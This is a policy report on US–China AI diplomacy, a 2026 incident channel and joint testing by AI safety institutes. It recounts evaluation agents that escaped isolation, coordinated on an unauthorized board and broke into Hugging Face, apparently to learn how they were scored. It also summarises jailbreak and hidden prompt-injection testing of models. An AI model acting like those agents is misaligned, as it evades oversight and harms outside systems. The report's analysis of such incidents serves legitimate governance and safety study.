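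Neither side can check that the other is keeping its word. As Sullivan himself explains, missiles and warheads can be counted and have signatures that sensors can detect, but an algorithm has none. Even a government that obtained one would struggle to work out everything it could do. An American inspector would have to examine the software inside China's command system, which Beijing would never allow, and technicians could change it the following week.

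The best argument for the pledge is that governments may later be tempted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If missiles get faster and warning times get shorter, someone in the military will eventually propose letting software order the response. A government that had promised its main rival not to do this would have to break its word, and officials who opposed the idea could cite a presidential commitment. Sullivan argued instead that there was a "long-term strategic risk" in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything in either field, and said that "you need to start somewhere". The pledge may also have been a bigger concession by Beijing than its wording suggests, if he is right that it separated China from Russia. The long negotiation fits that account, although mistrust of an American proposal would have caused the same delay.

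There is some evidence that the norm has lasted. In November 2025, a year after Lima, China published a white paper on arms control in which it called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. The Trump administration's renewed pledge of May 2026 is weaker evidence, because American policy had been the same since before Lima.

The statement has been less successful at opening talks on nuclear risk. Sullivan spoke of "building a foundation" for such work, but said in the same briefing that he had no assurances from the incoming administration. Twenty months later, the Arms Control Association could find no talks on putting the principle into practice. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 might take up the question, but it's hard to credit the Lima statement with that agreement, which came nearly two years later and under a different president.

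Several proposals would give the pledge more effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites Lima as proof that the two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues for a binding agreement, along with technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic stops in command systems that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation. An agreement on early warning would directly address the false alarm in the example above, but it would be much harder to negotiate than the Lima sentence because each government would have to at least outline how it decides that it is under attack.

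## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel through which either government could warn the other about a serious AI incident. This is the closest rivals have come to the crisis hotline in the catalogs. Both governments also put the channel in writing, which they never did while Biden was president. But by December 5 each had published only one sentence about it, and neither had said who would answer an alert or whether the channel was working.

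### From Beijing to Washington

Officials were preparing for AI talks before Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had joined the discussions, but the US was still waiting for China to name a counterpart for Bessent. Outside analysts suggested that a dialogue might eventually lead to an AI hotline.

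The state visit, from May 13 to 15, was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as Bessent had already said publicly (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*).

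Much of the advice that followed was about how to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, which the Chinese delegation had turned to export controls. The Carnegie Endowment argued that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal that eased those controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July commentary from the Brookings Institution (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), recommended a modest exchange of technical practice with no negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the exchange to cover cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but not chips, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. They wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts.

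A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China also favored a limited agenda, though hers was longer and included AI-enabled fraud and red lines in nuclear command. Her main condition was reciprocity. She argued that China would trade incident reports and testing methods with the United States but would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone.

The two sides met in New York on Sunday, September 20. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended, and the talks lasted eight hours, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么?* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Greer kept chip controls off the agenda. China took part even though three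 American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies on September 8 of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

Bessent pressed for an alert system at the New York meeting. According to Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), he said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. He also said he hoped for a shared view of major risks such as runaway AI agents. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was blander, calling the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

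Xi's state visit to Washington followed from September 23 to 25. On the last day, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included the dialogue and the channel. It is still strictly true that there was no formal agreement, since the two governments issued parallel statements and did not publish a signed agreement.

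### The American and Chinese texts

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an English text on September 26 as part of what Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) described as an eight-point consensus. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages from both governments, which are nearly the same length and follow the same order, so the diplomats probably worked from a common draft.

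| | White House | State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
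| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's State Council kept "AI", so either Beijing had not agreed to the term or it felt free to ignore the agreement in its own documents.

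The difference between "SI" and "AI" is mostly branding, but it could cause confusion later. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, a drone software failure or a piece of intelligence invented by a chatbot would not be an "SI incident". The administration clearly uses "SI" to mean AI in general, but a future one might not, and an official deciding whether to send an alert should not have to guess which meaning applies.

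The American wording, "by November", would have allowed an October meeting, but the Chinese wording, "in November", would not. Both governments used the word "next", which implies that they counted New York, not Geneva, as the first exchange. China's Ministry of Commerce explicitly called New York the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to a CCTV News headline of September 24.

The White House described the dialogue as already existing, but the two governments had only agreed to create the channel. They gave no location, operator or opening date for it. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by comparison, had an annex that specified the cable route, the teleprinters and a year's supply of spare parts.

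At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, so it is unclear where a warning about a military AI system would go.

### Did the November exchange take place?

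No public report has surfaced that the dialogue session took place, and neither government had issued a readout by December 5.

Beijing said little about the plans from the start. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson, when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would go. She told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese authorities, without naming them, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). Her ministry had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Her answer suggests that the ministry is not leading this time, which would fit a dialogue that grew out of trade talks between Bessent and He.

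On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming.

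Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and "concrete action" on what the leaders had already agreed, but Xinhua reported nothing about the dialogue or the channel. Bessent's account of the meeting was about human involvement in military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and said that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is an aggregator, and "minimum guardrails" means little without an official text.

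The mood in Shenzhen was friendly, with hand-holding and a brief hug (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). But on the same day, a US rule took effect requiring licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new chip curbs would test the détente.

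On November 24, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by Abiri (2026) on what the dialogue should cover next. A caption beside the article still listed the exchange as due in November.

Officials may have met quietly, let the date slip, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen counted. The last possibility is plausible because Bessent had tied the dialogue to that summit twice, in September and again in his speech. In that case, the "exchange" was part of one conversation between two presidents, with no sign of the technical experts whom MacCarthy and Schonander wanted in the room. A full separate session seems less likely, because in 2024 both governments published summaries the day after they met in Geneva. Still, two weeks of silence is only weak evidence that no such session took place.

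### The two agendas

In his speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) identified the testing methods and the alert channel as the dialogue's two concrete products.

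None of this would require American companies to do anything. That was presumably the attraction for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The fullest Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, and it often signals official thinking without binding the government. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to get to specifics in November. It listed three directions for the talks:

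- Agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. The two sides need to settle which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviors count as a serious loss of control.
- Fix the rules for reporting incidents. These would cover which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that does not comply.
- Place AI governance in a broader framework, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries.

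Yuyuan Tantian argued for the second item on the grounds that governments need a record of cases to learn how these risks develop, and need reports to build that record. The same reasoning underlies incident sharing in the catalogs, and it means the channel would be useful even in a year without a crisis. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try cooperating with China first if the federal government moved slowly.

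Both agendas include incident alerts but otherwise differ a good deal. The Chinese list omits the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed, and he did not call for bringing in other countries, as Beijing has since Geneva. The Chinese list also demands more of the channel by including consequences for failing to report, which would go beyond the usual voluntary confidence-building measure. This White House seems very unlikely to accept such consequences, and Beijing seems only slightly more likely to accept them for its own failures.

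### What a working channel needs

If an American AI agent escaped human control on a Sunday morning and started probing computers abroad, the channel would help only if someone in Washington recognized this as an event the two governments had agreed to report and knew which office in Beijing to contact. That office would need someone on duty who could understand a technical message and wake someone with authority. The message would have to arrive while Beijing could still act on it and contain facts Beijing could use. Beijing would then have to reply, because without a reply Washington could not tell whether Beijing was reassured, was preparing to retaliate or had not read the message.

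| Requirement | What it settles | What was public by December 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staffed contact points | Who sends and receives alerts, at any hour | Nothing. Bessent has led for the United States, but neither government has named an office |
| Definition of a reportable incident | When to send an alert | Only that it should be "serious" and, in Bessent's account, involve the sender's own models |
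| Time limit | How soon after the event | Only that warnings should be prompt |
| Agreed content | What the alert has to contain | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | Whether and when the other side must reply | Nothing |

EconoTimes likewise found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this in private. They could reasonably keep telephone numbers secret, but they have less reason to hide which agency is responsible or what counts as an incident, since companies would need to know both to report anything.

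The definition is the hardest item on the list. According to Wang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. If governments had passed on every case from July, the duty officers would have received about ten alerts a day and would soon have stopped treating them as urgent. Reporting only catastrophes might leave the line unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. A sensible threshold lies between these, perhaps at incidents that have crossed a border or could within days.

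Wang identified the question of who applies the threshold as the main open disagreement. Beijing fears that if each government decides for itself what counts as a serious threat to national security, the American definition will prevail in practice. A jointly written list of examples would reduce that problem, though each side would still have to judge its own cases.

Some of the other items are easier than they look. An alert could follow a short form stating which system was involved, when the incident began, whether it is still going on, whether anyone ordered it, and what the recipient should check. The recipient could meet a duty to answer by confirming within an hour that it had received and understood the message, without taking a position on who was to blame.

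### A worked example: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

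No channel existed in July, but the break-in would have been reportable under every description of the channel so far. It was serious and involved an American company's models, which meets Bessent's test. Yuyuan Tantian gave loss of control and escape as examples of what to report, and Elmgren and Koh included loss of control in their design.

The United States would have had to report the incident because the agents were American, but OpenAI held the facts. OpenAI would first have had to alert some part of the US government, which would then have had to alert Beijing. The September texts do not require any company to alert the government.

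Deciding when an alert is due is harder, because a deadline needs a starting point. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI notices something odd on a Monday, works out by Wednesday that its own agents were responsible, and tells the government on Thursday. A 24-hour limit that starts when the government learns of the incident would require an alert by Friday. If the limit started with the company's first suspicion, it would run out on Tuesday, before anyone knew what to report. One solution is to require a brief warning early and a fuller account later.

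Such a warning would have been useful to Beijing. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to check them for tampering. Chinese network operators could have looked for the same agents on their own systems.

Washington would also have had reasons to keep quiet. An alert would have told a rival how a leading American laboratory had failed to contain its own systems, and possibly how to exploit the same weakness. The company might have resisted too, since a company that expects to be in court is unlikely to want its government to send an early and possibly mistaken account abroad. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, November 2026). METR's findings were public within weeks, so an alert would have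 given Beijing information sooner, but perhaps not much more of it.

The channel would have mattered far more if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. Chinese defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American computers, which would have looked like a state operation. This is a problem for Elmgren and Koh's design, which would send incidents that one government blames on the other through different channels. If Beijing had made its accusation first, the American explanation that nobody had ordered the attack would have come through the wrong channel or not at all. If Washington had sent its alert first, Beijing might have read the same evidence as an accident. The speed of the alert may therefore decide whether such an incident stays a technical matter.

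### The Chinese cargo ship

A more alarming case became public two days before the New York talks. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, described a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Analysts had used AI in preparing the report, which circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The military began planning an operation in response.

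*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American forces came close to boarding the ship and that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Wang, citing the CNN account, adds that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, aircraft were already in the air, and a senior analyst who reread the report had the operation stopped. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter.

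It is unclear how much the software was to blame for the mistake. The Straits Times reported that an analyst had misidentified the cargo, so the error was human as well as technical. Such errors will usually involve both, and the analyst's role is one reason a promise to keep humans involved would not have prevented this one.

Several commentators have inferred that the near miss led to the incident channel. Wang based this case on timing, noting that CNN reported the near miss on September 18, the talks opened on September 20, and the agreement appeared on September 26. He conceded that neither government had connected the two. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May and analysts were discussing a hotline before that. The near miss took place in the spring, so it could have influenced American officials before CNN reported it,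 but nobody who took part in the talks has said that it did.

The channel probably would not have helped on the day. The American officers believed the report, so they had no AI incident to declare. They needed a way to ask Beijing what the ship was carrying, but they would have been unlikely to ask, because the question would have warned the crew and a denial would not have convinced them. If they had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, the channel could have carried an explanation afterwards. Even then, the planned memorandum on military crisis communications would have suited the case better than a civilian line for technical facts.

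### Would anyone answer?

The record of US–China hotlines is poor. As Elmgren and Koh noted, China did not answer calls after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001, and in 2023 its military refused a call from the American defense secretary after the balloon incident. The equipment worked well enough each time, but Beijing chose not to talk. The September texts would not stop it from refusing again.

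Supporters of the AI channel reply that the failures mostly involved the wrong institutions. Elmgren and Koh recommended civilian agencies because governments are most likely to cut military contacts when they want to show anger. They admitted that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks. They also wanted both governments to formally recognize the arrangement, with provisions for renewal, so that it would have staff and money between crises.

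In a related reply, Kelly and colleagues argued that a hotline works better between people who already talk. The title of their article calls for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren looked for a precedent in the maritime talks the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. They concluded that the United States and China can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from it.

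The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. That 20-month gap is long for a mechanism meant to manage dangerous encounters, but the talks returned in the same form, which the Geneva dialogue did not.

The supporters' argument is persuasive for incidents that neither government wanted and that have not yet hurt the other side. Beijing would lose nothing by acknowledging a warning about runaway agents at Hugging Face. The argument is much weaker for an incident that kills Chinese citizens or looks like an attack, because anger and suspicion would then affect civilian agencies too. The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 came in similar circumstances. Routinely exchanging small alerts and automatic acknowledgments might make silence more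 awkward, but no one can know that until a serious incident occurs.

### Grading the channel

On the evidence to December 5, 2026, the incident channel counts as "stated" between rivals. Both governments committed to it in published texts, so it ranks above "discussed". To count as "set up", it would need an office, a procedure or at least a tested line, and neither government has announced any of these. On November 10, Bessent was still referring to an agreement to establish the channel.

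The dialogue has progressed further than the incident channel. China's commerce ministry says the AI session in New York was the dialogue's first exchange. If that session counts, the two governments have used the dialogue once, and it earns the same grade as the Geneva talks. It also shares their weakness, which is that there is no public record of a second exchange.

The channel's grade could rise quickly. A test message between two named offices would be enough, and would take less diplomacy than the agreement itself.

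## Cooperation among government AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and within a year the two institutes were testing American models before release. This work matches two measures in the 2023 workshop catalog: sharing datasets and evaluations, and collaborative red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Governments have carried out both measures repeatedly, but only with their allies.

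An evaluation usually starts with a set of tasks. Staff ask the model exam questions, or give it software tools and see whether it can finish a job such as breaking into a practice network. Specialists may watch it work, and red teams try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. A score means little by itself, so testers compare it with the scores of other models or human experts.

### From a bilateral agreement to a network

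The American and British governments agreed on April 1, 2024, that their institutes would work together. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore exchanging staff. They would also share information across all their activities, as far as national law and their contracts allowed. These contracts presumably include those with AI companies, which decide whether to give an institute early access to a model.

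Other partnerships formed that spring. UK AISI announced one with Canada's institute, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that the EU's AI Office and the US institute had agreed to develop evaluation tools together.

In May, ten states and the EU turned these links into a plan for a network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps that signatories "may" take, including sharing information about what models can do, monitoring AI harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly writing evaluations. It qualifies several of these steps with "as appropriate". The signatories wanted a network "among key partners", so they planned from the start to limit membership.

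The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US institute as chair. Kenya was a member although it had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not become members in their own right.

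The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out members' plans to conduct research, work toward common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results, and share tools with countries in every region. It lists joint tests only as something the work "may include". Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute. Some of that research concerns content provenance, another item in the workshop catalog.

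### Testing Claude and o1 before release

The American and British institutes had already gone beyond their agreement by testing a model before its public release. Anthropic gave them early access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI did the same with o1, released on December 5. In both cases the institutes gave the company their findings before the release and published a summary a few weeks after it.

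The two teams worked less closely than the word "joint" suggests. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran "separate but complementary tests", each with its own tasks, and then compared the results, with older models' scores for reference. The figures for o1 come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model, same round | o1 | Best reference model, same round |
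| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, mostly from private tests | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes' hacking tests gave opposite results. In the American test, o1 outperformed every reference model, but in the British test it scored ten points below the best one. Claude beat every reference model in the British test but trailed the best one in the American test, though only by one challenge out of 40. Both results could be right, since the institutes set different tasks. In the American test, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, so its lead would have been smaller on a test with fewer of them.

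The scores from the two rounds do not match. Upgraded Claude scored 57 percent at improving another model in the first round, but the best reference score in the second was 49 percent, even though Upgraded Claude was one of the reference models. No model scored above 36 percent on the British hacking tasks in the first round, but one of the four reference models scored 46 percent in the second, and all four had been part of the first round. The institutes may have changed how they ran the tests, or may not have run every reference model on every task. NIST also warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error, and that o1 had trouble using the tools it was given until the testers adapted their setup. A foreign government told only that a model was "on par" with its predecessors would have learned very little.

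The red teaming of Claude gave a clearer result. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the UK institute used both public and private ones. Both usually got past the safeguards they tested, and both observed that other companies' models had the same weakness. Because their attacks partly differed, their shared conclusion is more credible than either institute's finding alone.

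Only the US institute published biology results, as Britain's institute chose not to publish its own. Claude by itself scored well below human experts on most sets of research questions, but with specialist biology software it sometimes beat them. If this kind of cooperation is extended to rivals, governments will probably share their most sensitive results last.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

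During those tests, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights (the files needed to run it), on three public benchmarks. They said two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but used them because the aim was to find out what happens when several governments test the same model. The results are in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

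The first benchmark consists of grade-school math problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore measured a score of 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. A gap of more than six points is large for a test with right and wrong answers, so the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

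The second benchmark tests reading, and includes questions the passage doesn't answer to see whether the model makes something up. The scores differed here because the teams prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and spent extra time tuning their prompts, and it scored 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would see.

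If two governments agreed to warn each other about any model that scored above 80 on a dangerous task, differences between testers as large as these would lead one government to send a warning about a model that the other had scored below 80. The second might then suspect the first of exaggerating, or the first might suspect the second of hiding something. Countries that trust each other can settle this in a weekly call, which is how the three institutes coordinated the pilot. The pilot is therefore good evidence that rivals would need to agree on a test procedure as well as a threshold. It also shows that resolving a disagreement can require sharing code and logs, since the teams found the cause of the math discrepancy only after they had done so.

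The third benchmark covered fourteen languages, and only the US institute ran it. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had given it worked examples in English for every language, which may have made its reasoning less consistent in languages other than English. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages, then agents

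Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the network's second exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates it to February 2025. The exercise examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in another language, such as Telugu.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which the institutes translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking into nine other languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and then speakers of each language graded them again.

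Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, by at most about 10 to 15 percent. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the gap was not limited to languages with little training data. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories. These figures are rough because the institutes did only one run per language and had few human graders.

The lessons about method will probably last longer than the scores:

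- Literal translation is not enough. A Japanese prompt with English names in it tests something slightly different from the original, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom other countries' readers would not know.
- Models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, for instance in Malay, Mandarin and Kiswahili. An AI grader could easily mistake the warning for a refusal.
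- In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which would be impolite. A test that counts explicit refusals may therefore underrate them.

Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI grader is a promising baseline but that people still have to check its grades, especially on mixed answers like these.

In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the exercise around its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. It had two strands, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint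 testing exercise* (2025).

The first strand used 158 tasks, split evenly between fraud and leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. In a third group, no one intended harm, but the task itself could lead to a leak. For example, the user might ask the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. An agent that refused a harmless request failed the task. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could be sent.

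Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that tasks with no malicious actor were hard for agents to handle and hard to grade. Agents could miss that information was sensitive or misjudge who would see it, and human and AI graders disagreed partly because people hold different views about what a careful assistant should do. Singapore's institute then took part in a follow-up exercise with more realistic tasks. American and Chinese officials will have some trouble agreeing on which model behaviors count as an "incident" if graders from friendly countries can't agree on whether an agent leaked a secret.

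The two reports list nine participating members, not including the United States, although the US institute had helped lead the pilot. But Singapore's institute wrote that it had tested with nine others, and Japan's AI Safety Institute counted ten countries, which would be the whole network. American staff may have played a small part that their government preferred not to publicize, or the two institutes may have counted every member, whether or not it took part.

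### The word "safety" disappears

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a meeting in San Diego in December, the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a focus on long-term priorities and argues that reliable testing will help people trust and adopt AI. It doesn't mention risk, and "safety" appears only in the network's old name.

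The change was smaller than the names suggest, since the joint exercises had always been mainly about method. The narrower purpose probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, because a government that dislikes global rules on AI has to concede less to take part in a network about measurement than in one about safety.

The members published a list of key practices and open questions in early 2026 and completed their first full guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that summer. The document is meant for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, and keep logs. Three of these four topics match problems in the 2024 pilot. In a companion article, Canada's institute argued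 that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as working jailbreaks or test questions on biological weapons.

CAISI still contributes to this work. The United States remains a member of the network, whose guidance builds on a NIST document. CAISI and the British institute also signed agreements in 2026 to help test Microsoft's frontier models, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Much of what CAISI now shares is available to anyone, including the Chinese government. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for public comment until February 2027.

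The US center's mandate has become more national, though. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems", protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This mandate is poorly suited to reassuring Beijing.

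CAISSI may also lose some of the people its partners know. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported on October 12, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

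### Testing Chinese models

CAISI has also tested Chinese models, starting in September 2025 with three from DeepSeek. The tests were part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluations of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help because the company publishes its models' weights.

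NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, malicious instructions were 12 times more likely to hijack agents built on one DeepSeek model than agents built on American models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

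Those are large gaps, and customers choosing a model to build on had good reason to want the figures. But the evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a cabinet secretary used the results to advertise American products. An institute that wanted to build confidence with China would have given DeepSeek the findings first, as the American and British institutes did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

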